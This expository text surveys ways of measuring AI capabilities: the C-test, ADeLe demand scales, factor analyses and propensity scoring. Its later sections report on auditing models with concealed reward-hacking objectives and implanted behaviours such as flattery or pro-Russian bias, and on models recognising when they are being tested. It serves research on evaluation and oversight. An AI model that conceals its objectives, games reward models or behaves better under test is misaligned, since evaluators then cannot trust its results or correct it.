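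The program looked for keywords such as "next", "number" and "series" to identify the type of question. For a series of numbers, it tried a few standard rules, such as adding a constant, multiplying by a constant, or adding the last two numbers. For word puzzles, it searched a list of 25,143 words. It could not handle questions involving pictures, directions or comparisons, or odd-one-out questions. When it could not handle a question with $n$ possible answers, Sanghi and Dowe gave it $1/n$ of a point, the average score from guessing. They reformatted most of the questions by hand before entering them.

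The program scored an average of 96 on 12 tests, close to the human average of 100. Its scores on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck ranged from 95 to 112.5, but it scored only 59 and 60 on two others. It did well on tests with a lot of mathematics and patterns, and badly on those that depended on language and general knowledge.

Some of the questions would not have met the C-test's standard of one defensible answer. One of Sanghi and Dowe's examples asks for two letters that complete the word beginning "wi" and start the word ending "nt". The letters "de" give "wide" and "dent", but "se" and "re" work just as well.

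Nobody concluded that the program was as intelligent as an average person. IQ tests can be short because people's abilities are correlated, which makes a few narrow tasks a fair guide to their wider abilities. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* that this may not be true of other populations. Sanghi's program could continue a number series but could not follow directions or spot the odd one out, which a person who can continue the series can almost certainly do. The average score hid this gap, but separate scores for each kind of task would have shown it.

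Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied to Detterman that IQ tests are not suitable for machines. If psychologists assembled a new battery of questions that machines fail, programmers would soon adapt, and the psychologists would have to keep replacing it. Like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, the battery would separate people from present-day machines without measuring intelligence.

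They also argued that researchers cannot simply apply factor analysis to machines. A loading is a correlation across a population, and machines have no natural population to sample. A programmer could write a program that solves hard items and fails easy ones. The Thurstones had seen a mild form of this problem among people, warning that a vocabulary test might measure verbal comprehension in schoolchildren but only speed in college graduates, who know all the words. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that machines need tests with mathematically defined difficulty and no assumptions about the subject.

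This is a good argument against IQ tests, but the C-test has the same weakness. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo admit that Sanghi's program solved some items of high complexity and could score slightly better than people on the C-test overall. They call this "a fatal torpedo" for their research plan, though not for the theory linking induction with short programs.

The theory explains why the program did so well. $Kt$ measures how long a search takes if it starts with no knowledge, but Sanghi had supplied the most common rules in advance. This left the program little to search for, so part of the credit belongs to the programmer, as with Deep Blue. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) notes that a few preset rules will earn points whenever simple series make up a substantial part of the test.

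### Difficulty for a subject that already knows a great deal

According to Hernández-Orallo, few evaluators had adopted the C-test or the tests that followed it by 2020. In October 2026 he published a new version, C-test ONE, in which difficulty depends on what a well-informed subject would have to add to its existing knowledge. A language model with 14 billion parameters replaces the original's very simple programming language, and the "programs" are descriptions in ordinary words.

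For example, the series might be Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. The description "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is enough for a model to continue it. The length of a description in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives it after reading the series, so a probability of one in a thousand gives a length of about 10 bits. The number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes to reach its answer takes the place of running time, and its logarithm is added to the length.

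A language model continues 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 correctly without any description, so the length of the program is zero and only the running time counts. Series like those that Sanghi's program could solve are therefore at the bottom of the scale, and solving them gives almost no credit. This answers the objection for rules that are common knowledge, but a programmer could still build in rules that the reference model doesn't know.

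Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models. They did worse on items with a higher $Kt$ (rank correlation −0.79). Their ability scores had a correlation of 0.76 with Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. Because this comparison included at most twelve models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

The new test can also include items that no current model solves. Applying a rule is much easier than discovering it, so a small model can check that a description produces the series even when far stronger models cannot find the description. Hernández-Orallo estimates that the certified items cover a range of about 190 bits beyond the strongest model he tested. But the pipeline uses a language model to search for shorter descriptions and doesn't try every possible one, so an item's difficulty rating is only an upper limit. A more capable system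 may find a shortcut that makes the item much easier than rated.

The ratings also depend on the reference model and on the culture reflected in its training text, so the problem of choosing a reference machine remains. The items now mix knowledge with reasoning, since a subject has to recall the countries before putting them in order. But every item is still a series to continue, so measuring abilities such as planning would require other exercises.

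## ADeLe: scoring test items by the abilities they demand

Many existing test questions for AI require abilities that a letter series does not. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and rated the demands of each question on 18 scales. They called the result ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". The team included Hernández-Orallo, who had helped design the C-test. *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

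### Eighteen demands on one scale

Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make a question harder without requiring another ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in a book or on the internet, where a model could have memorized the answer. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer. Without it, a question made up of ten easy sums could be mistaken for a hard arithmetic problem.

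For each scale, a rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three example questions at each level. The language model GPT-4o applied every rubric to every question, reasoning step by step before choosing a level, which produced 289,944 ratings. The table gives its ratings for two questions. One, from the medical calculation benchmark MedCalcBench, is about a 58-year-old man. The other, about a population, is much easier.

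| Demand | Medical question | Population question |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and scanning | 2 | 0 |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 1 |
| Verbal expression | 1 | 1 |
| Learning and abstraction | 0 | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 2 |
| Critical thinking | 2 | 1 |
| Knowing what one knows | 1 | 1 |
| Modelling other minds | 0 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 1 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 1 |
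| Spatial reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 5 | 0 |
| Everyday knowledge | 0 | 1 |
| Knowledge of formal sciences | 2 | 1 |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 4 | 0 |
| Knowledge of social sciences | 0 | 0 |
| Atypicality | 3 | 0 |
| Volume | 2 | 1 |

The medical question needs little arithmetic but a lot of medical and scientific knowledge, so a model that fails it probably lacks that knowledge. Each question also has a nineteenth number, unguessability, which is the chance that a guess will be wrong (75% for a question with four options). A program calculates it from the number of options, without a rubric, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

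Zhou and colleagues wanted a given level to mean the same difficulty on every scale. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$. Nearly everyone can answer at level 1, one person in a hundred at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. They based this rule on education statistics for the knowledge scales, then extended it to the other scales.

One of their examples suggests that the rule is loose. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the person being tested has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this might be level 4 for modelling other minds, which would mean that one person in a thousand gets it right. But most five-year-olds pass. The levels are therefore more reliable for ranking questions on one scale than for comparing a 4 in social understanding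 with a 4 in logic. The C-test avoided this problem by calculating difficulty from the series itself, but nobody knows how to do that for a question about medicine.

### How well the ratings agree

Nobody can look up the true level of a question, so Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with people's. Five members of the team rated 50 questions for each of the 18 scales, with three of them rating each question. The raters then met to discuss every question on which their ratings differed by two or more levels, and settled the rest by majority.

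They measured agreement with an index called $r_{WG}$. It compares the variance $s^2$ of the ratings that a question received with the variance of ratings chosen at random. Random choices among six levels have a variance of $(6^2-1)/12 \approx 2.92$, so

$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{2.92}$$

Agreement among the people averaged 0.83 before their meeting, and agreement between GPT-4o and the agreed ratings averaged 0.86. (The preprint's main text calls the GPT-4o figures correlations, but its methods section gives them as $r_{WG}$.) Researchers generally regard anything above 0.7 as good agreement. This is a lenient standard, because two raters who always differ by one level have a variance of 0.5 and still score 0.83. GPT-4o would score 0.86 if it missed the agreed level by one on four questions out of five and matched it on the rest.

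GPT-4o therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but a single rating could easily be a level too high or too low. The human raters were also members of the team, and outsiders less familiar with the rubrics might agree less.

### Reading an ability from a curve

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate at each level of demand. Most questions make several demands at once, so they count a question at a given level of a scale only if none of its other demands is higher. For example, the population question counts towards "identifying relevant information" at level 2, because all its other demands are lower. They exclude the medical question from that scale because a model could easily fail it due to its level 5 demand in applied sciences.

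This rule reduces the confusion between abilities but doesn't remove it. A question at level 4 in logic may also be at level 4 in mathematics, and a model that fails it may lack either ability. Questions that demand only one ability, like some exercises in the battery about opening a safe, would avoid this problem, but Zhou and colleagues found very few in existing benchmarks.

They then fit a logistic curve to the success rates:

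$$P(\text{success at level } l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,a(l-\theta)}}$$

The curve falls as demand rises, and $a$ sets how steeply. The model's ability, $\theta$, is the demand level $l$ at which it has a 50% chance of success. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, so it should correctly answer half of the questions at that level, a larger share of easier questions and a smaller share of harder ones.

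In practice, Zhou and colleagues calculate ability as the area under the curve, which is $\frac{1}{a}\ln(1+e^{a\theta})$. With $a=1$ and $\theta=4.3$, the area is 4.31, so the two definitions give almost the same value. They differ for very weak models, because the area is always positive even when $\theta$ is negative.

An ability score depends much less on the mix of questions than an average does. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. If someone repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, that average would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the ability score. The ability score depends only on the model's own results, so adding other models to the study does not change it.

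Ability scores are less reliable at the top of the scale. Some models still answered many level 5 questions correctly, so their curves had not fallen to 50% by that level. To bring the curves down, Zhou and colleagues assumed that every model's success rate reaches zero at level 20, and ability scores above 5 partly reflect this assumption. The researchers propose a second rubric to divide the hardest questions into levels from 5 to 10 and above.

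### Predicting success on new questions

Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Zhou and colleagues get better predictions from an assessor, a separate program that learns from a model's past results to estimate the model's chance of success on a new question. A company could use an assessor to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, or to withhold an answer likely to be wrong.

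Their assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of tests, such as whether the demand for logic is above 3. The assessor's only inputs are the question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability. They compared it with two assessors that use the question's text. One is a random forest whose input is the average of numerical codes for the words' meanings. The other is a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success.

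The first number in each cell below is the AUROC, the probability that the assessor predicts a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The second number is the calibration error, the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate. All figures are averages over 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

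| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Word codes | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranks questions just as well as the demand levels do. The demand levels have a clear advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the word codes are no better than guessing. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training an assessor on the demand levels took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model.

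The advantage is smaller for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1 on unfamiliar benchmarks, the demand levels scored 0.710 and the fine-tuned model 0.704. For GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, the scores were 0.826 and 0.740. The demand levels were still far better calibrated for o1, with an error of 0.015 compared with 0.095 for the fine-tuned model. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker ranking partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models to fail.

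Microsoft was one of the institutions behind the study, and its summary, *ADeLe*, puts prediction accuracy on new tasks at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. This may be a loose description of the AUROC. In the preprint, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on unfamiliar ones. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean 88% of predictions are right. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so an assessor that always predicted success would be right 71% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

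### What the profiles showed about benchmarks

To measure an ability well, a benchmark needs questions that demand different levels of that ability and little of any other. Most of the 20 benchmarks fall short in one way or the other. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is meant to measure logical reasoning but also demands a good deal of several other abilities. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time contain questions within a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't distinguish a good model from a better one. Across the collection, most questions demand no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds.

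The ADeLe Team later published a chart comparing what 14 of the benchmarks are said to measure with what they do measure. Each benchmark's percentage seems to be the share of the listed abilities that are in both categories. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest at 40%. Nine benchmarks scored 0%, including those based on the SAT and the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

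A test can score 0% even if every question uses the claimed ability. If every question demands logic at level 3, a model needs logic to pass, but the results cannot show how much logic it has beyond that level. Whether a test counts as measuring an ability also depends on how wide a range of levels the team requires, and on GPT-4o's ratings, which are often a level off.

### What the profiles showed about models

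Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models did better in logic and mathematics, as expected, but also in identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. The result for understanding other minds comes from only about 300 questions. Making a model larger brought diminishing returns. Llama-3.1-405B had only slightly higher abilities than a version with 90 billion parameters.

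Zhou and colleagues also offer an explanation of why studies disagree about whether AI can reason. Benchmarks of "reasoning" differ greatly in how much reasoning they demand, and according to Microsoft the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding one and below 15% on a demanding one. Two researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake. The profiles estimate the level of demand at which a model's reasoning starts to fail, rather than giving a yes-or-no answer.

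The strongest of the 15 models in the preprint, o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly. Microsoft's summary of the *Nature* version also mentions GPT-5, from 2025. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it built the battery. The team chose benchmarks on which models of about GPT-4's strength scored below 75%, and many of those questions are probably too easy to measure the best models of 2026.

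### Letting the scores choose the abilities

Zhou and colleagues chose their list of abilities before testing any model. Researchers can instead use factor analysis to find abilities in the pattern of scores, as the Thurstones did with schoolchildren. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues did this for 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variation in scores, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning.

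Training affected the factors differently. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text. A single score would partly hide this trade-off.

The evidence for exactly these three factors is weak. The factor model scored 0.70 on a standard index of how well it reproduces the observed correlations, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit from so few language models, and a second statistical method gave much the same factors. But two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT account for nearly four fifths of the variation on the reasoning factor, scoring 3.6 and 3.1 when no other model scored above 1.04. That factor may therefore reflect whatever OpenAI did differently in training them as much as a general ability to reason.

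Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, got a different result from a much larger sample of 591 models, each scored on 12 tests. They expected four abilities below a general one: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, other specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. That structure failed because it implied negative variances, which are impossible. A general factor explained 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Only one narrower factor remained, and it mixed knowledge with reading.

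Ilić and Gignac suggest that the general factor is stronger in machines partly because their tests had hundreds of questions, which left little random error in the scores, and because none of the tests measured spatial ability. Test length does not fully explain the difference, since the average correlation among the six shortest tests was still 0.63, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 between mental tests in people. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor represents intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise a model acquired in training.

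Newer work also points to one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. The paper treats this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which appear to measure the same thing. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which also applies factor analysis to models, describes the comparison with psychology as mathematical rather than cognitive. On this view, a factor need not correspond to any mechanism inside the models.

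The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis works better for people than for models because human abilities change slowly. The analysis relies on differences between scores, so it cannot find an ability that every model in the sample shares or that every model lacks. Comprehension was the largest of the three factors in 2023, when some models could barely follow a passage. It could disappear from a sample of current models because all of them understand plain text. The factors also depend on the tests. Epoch AI found two dimensions in a similar analysis that used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

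This is a strong objection to using factors as a permanent scale. I find the team's other argument less convincing. They claim that one to three factors are inconsistent with the uneven abilities people observe in models, but a general factor that explains 66% of the variation leaves about a third for particular strengths and weaknesses. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) confirms that the three-factor model falls below the usual standard of fit, but a poor fit in one small sample is not evidence that 18 abilities are better.

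Zhou and colleagues' results raise doubts about whether all 18 scales are needed. Some of the demands usually occur together, and an assessor that used only the six most informative scales predicted success almost as well as one that used them all. The ADeLe Team now says that the initial choice of abilities matters little, provided that researchers test how well the list predicts results and keep the useful parts. If so, the predictions support the method of rating questions more than this particular list of abilities.

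### Borrowing the list from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading classification of human mental abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

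The separate scores are informative because they show a weakness that most benchmarks don't test for. The total is harder to interpret. A system that could never remember anything from one day to the next could still score 90%, although it would be unable to do most jobs.

The human list may also not suit machines, because psychologists based it on how people differ. It therefore omits anything that all healthy people do about equally well. Zhou and colleagues took their cognitive abilities from a list that draws on animal research and AI as well as human psychology, and they left out working memory and processing speed because these are not very informative about AI systems.

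Google DeepMind proposed another set of abilities in March 2026, in a framework for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence. The ADeLe Team considers it better grounded than Hendrycks's, but objects that neither framework rates tasks on general scales, so neither can predict whether a model will succeed at a particular task. The team made a rival method, so it is not a neutral judge. Hendrycks aimed to measure how far AI is from human versatility, not to predict individual answers.

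In June 2025 the OECD published another set of scales, which experts use to assign levels to AI systems. The ADeLe Team accepts that this method is simpler and useful to policymakers, but prefers scores calculated from a model's answers. An expert can consider abilities that no benchmark covers, though experts may disagree about the level.

### What a model tends to do

A model can have every ability a task demands and still fail because of a habit, such as guessing when it should decline to answer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extends the ADeLe method to such habits, which it calls propensities. More ability never makes a model perform worse, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak.

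Suppose a model must choose between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. On average these pay 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so the second is best. A very cautious model takes the first and a reckless one the third. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a band of suitable propensities, from $b_l$ to $b_u$, and model the chance of success as

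$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's propensity. The first $\sigma$ is small if $\theta$ is too low for the question, and the second is small if $\theta$ is too high. The factor $A$ makes the chance of success 1 in the middle of the band, and the slope $a$ is steeper when the band is narrower. If $b_u$ is infinite, no propensity is too high, and the formula becomes the usual curve for an ability.

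The width of the band depends on how much the options differ in value. If a red pot contains 100 dollars and a blue pot 101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot contains 200, only a strong preference does.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering beyond one's knowledge. For each they wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions, so that failures would mostly reflect the propensity. They then instructed 12 models to lean one way or the other, at seven strengths, and checked whether the measured propensity changed with the instruction. The correlation was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, but only four of the 12 models reached that level for seeking company. The models also differed without any instruction; Llama 3.2, for example,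 strongly favoured risk.

Propensities improved predictions a little. One test used 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided. Supplementing the 18 ADeLe demands with the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge raised the average AUROC by just under 0.02. On six existing benchmarks, adding three propensities made no significant difference when the assessor had already seen questions from the same benchmark. On unfamiliar benchmarks, it raised the AUROC by 0.019, and 10 of the 12 models showed an improvement.

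These gains are small, but the benchmarks mostly test factual knowledge and reasoning, where propensities matter less than ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more when models act as agents over long periods or deal with other people, but they have not yet tested this. Their method also assumes that a model's answers to test questions match its behaviour elsewhere. A reckless model that recognised the test and chose cautious answers would be scored as cautious.

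## Auditing a trained model: hidden objectives and recognised tests

Evaluators who suspect that a model behaves better when it recognises a test can inspect the model's internals. This is harder than reading ordinary software, even though the program that runs a neural network is short and fairly simple.

### Why reading the code explains so little

A network passes its input through a series of layers made up of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. With inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a learned constant $b$, a common type of neuron computes

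$$\max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)$$

Language models also have steps that combine information from different words, but these are ordinary arithmetic too. A programmer can write the whole program in a few hundred lines, and a colleague can review it in a day.

Reviewing the code would show whether the program does its arithmetic correctly, but almost nothing about how the model behaves. That depends on the weights, so the same code can run a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that gives honest advice and one that somebody has trained to favour a foreign government. The model has about 70 billion weights. Reading one a second would take more than 2,000 years, and the reader would learn little because a single weight usually means nothing by itself. Basili and Selby's code readers could describe a program block by block because a programmer had written each block for a purpose, but nobody chose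 the individual weights that way.

### What verification tools can prove

Because the arithmetic is simple, people can prove some things about a network without understanding its weights, despite Sifakis's claim that only black-box testing applies. The usual property is local robustness, which means that no small change to an input changes the network's answer. For an image classifier, let $x_0$ be a picture, $c$ its correct label, $f_j(x)$ the network's score for label $j$, and $\epsilon$ the largest permitted change to any pixel. The tool has to prove that, for every picture $x$,

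$$\max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f_c(x) > f_j(x) \text{ for every other label } j$$

A tiny network shows how such a proof works. Its only input, $x$, ranges from −1 to 1. Its two neurons compute $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$. The output is 1.5 minus both values, and the answer is right if the output is above zero. A quick method works out the range of each value in turn. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the output seems to lie between −0.5 and 1.5, which doesn't rule out a wrong answer.

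This range is too wide because the two neurons can never both reach 1, so the tool splits the problem into two cases. If $x$ is zero or more, $\max(0,-x)$ is 0, and if $x$ is negative, $\max(0,x)$ is 0. The output is at least 0.5 in both cases, which proves the property. But each split can double the number of cases, and a network with 300 such neurons has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive neurons, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Tools therefore try to calculate tight ranges first and split only when they have to.

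Developers of these tools compete every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven. A tool earns ten points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong result. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines range calculations with splitting.

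The competition's problems include small networks of 300 neurons each that advise drones on avoiding collisions, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Llama 3.3 70B has about 500 times as many parameters as VGG-16. A robustness proof also covers only small changes to one input. Ladner and colleagues still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

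These proofs have the same problem as Bentley's. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but the networks run on rounded numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specified limits by a small margin, so the judges could count both one tool's proof of a property and another's refutation of it as right. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to meet the specification exactly. If its output meets the specification only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the judges do not penalise a rival that proved the property. The organisers admit that this cannot settle every borderline case.

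A larger obstacle for language models is the lack of a specification. Nobody can write a formula that defines secretly flattering users or pursuing an aim the developers did not intend, so a verification tool has no property to prove.

### Looking for meaning in the numbers

Interpretability is the study of what a network's internal numbers represent and how they produce its behaviour. Researchers mostly examine activations, the values the neurons compute as the model reads or writes text. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with the text.

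A linear probe is one of the simplest tools. Researchers record the model's activations $a$ for two kinds of text, such as tests and real conversations, and find a vector $w$ and a number $b$ for which $w \cdot a + b$ is usually positive for one kind and negative for the other. If this works on new texts, the activations contain information about the difference. The model may not use that information, so researchers also try steering. They add a chosen vector to the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

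A sparse autoencoder looks for many concepts at once. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of features:

$$a \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero for all but a few features at a time. To work out what a feature stands for, a researcher looks at the texts in which it is strongest. If they are all about government regulation, the researcher labels the feature "government regulation", though that label may be wrong.

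### A blind audit of a model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model had learned to conceal. They trained the objective into the model themselves so that they would know the right answer in advance.

Developers often train an assistant with a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Reward models make systematic mistakes, which the assistant can learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents describing 52 supposed mistakes, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes but not others. The model also exploited mistakes that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general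 aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits. Further training taught it not to reveal this aim when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. The successful teams drew on three kinds of evidence:

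- **Training data.** The invented documents were in the data and described the supposed mistakes openly, so anyone who searched for the right words could find them.
- **Internals.** Sparse autoencoders can connect an odd answer with its cause. If the same feature is strong when the model adds chocolate to a recipe and when it reads about reward models, an auditor has a reason to investigate reward models.
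- **Behaviour.** The model's odd habits were visible in conversation, and auditors could also try to get round its training in secrecy. One method is to have the model write the user's next message. The secrecy training applied to its replies as an assistant, so it may reveal more in the user's role.

The audit shows that auditors with enough access can find a concealed objective. Every successful team had both the weights and the training data, and the losing team had neither, so we can't tell whether either one alone would have been enough.

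### White-box and black-box tools compared

Four teams are too few for a comparison of methods, and a team that has learned the answer cannot audit the same model again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They combined two ways of implanting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gave four models per behaviour and 56 in total.

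The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished every audit with ten guesses. An audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right. Results for some of the tools were:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Uses internals | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | no | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with many generated prompts | no | 53.2% |
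| Fixing the reply's opening words, with many generated prompts | no | 51.6% |
| Reading transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | no | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the audited model's internals, but they worked well only when another model generated varied prompts for them. Without such prompts, they did no better than ordinary conversation. The agent often failed to use these tools, and never tried the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the audits where it was available.

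White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from invented documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations and had the same weaker training. On those with the stronger training, they lowered success by three or four percentage points. Steering towards honesty was harmful partly because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

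The model's internals sometimes provided the decisive clue. One model argued against AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation, and the agent discovered this in one of 16 audits by conversation. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight audits, but two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15. With another model, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder pointed to programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have followed up that clue.

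AuditBench gave its agent no tool for searching the training data, which all the successful teams in 2025 had. Having the model continue raw text may partly make up for this. This method succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on invented documents, probably because those models tended to write similar documents. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a behaviour implanted by brief training may be easier to find than one that develops gradually.

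### Volkswagen and the recognisable test

The models in AuditBench hid their behaviour only when asked about it directly. A system that can detect when it is being tested could hide far more, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. The cars met American limits on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but when engineers at West Virginia University drove two of them on ordinary roads with portable instruments in 2013, one emitted up to 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had used software to cheat the tests.

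Moritz Contag and colleagues later analysed the firmware, the software stored in the cars' engine controllers, and described the code in *How They Did It* (2017). The code compared the distance the car had covered at each moment with the distance it would have covered by then in the official test. If the two matched, the controller kept emissions low.

Repeating the laboratory test would have given the same false result each time. The road tests exposed the problem because the software could not recognise them, and the firmware analysis then revealed the cause. A network that recognises tests has no equivalent line of code to find. It may have learned to distinguish tests from ordinary use without its developers intending it.

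How much this distorts a result depends on how well the system recognises tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in all situations it classifies as real, and only in those. If it recognises a share $r$ of tests and mistakes a share $q$ of real situations for tests, it misbehaves in $1-r$ of the tests and $1-q$ of real use. With $r = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$, it misbehaves in 20% of tests and 80% of real use. Volkswagen's software could recognise tests more easily, because the official test always followed the same course.

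### How often models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. Each model read 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, 413 of them from tests, and answered up to five questions about each. The AUROC for ranking tests above real cases ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three large companies scored highest in its family.

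The models' ratings partly reflected features other than whether a conversation was a test. Every model rated real conversations as less test-like if a Claude model had written the replies, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues corrected for part of this effect. The test records also included many short questions and answers, which the models may have recognised as tests from their format alone.

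A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. Evaluators can count how often it does so in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In one set of 2025 tests for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of its runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, later that year, the share rose from 20% to 80% during training. The true rates of recognition may be higher, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

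*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned because references to being tested appeared too often in the model's output for the results to be reliable.

### What internals revealed about recognition

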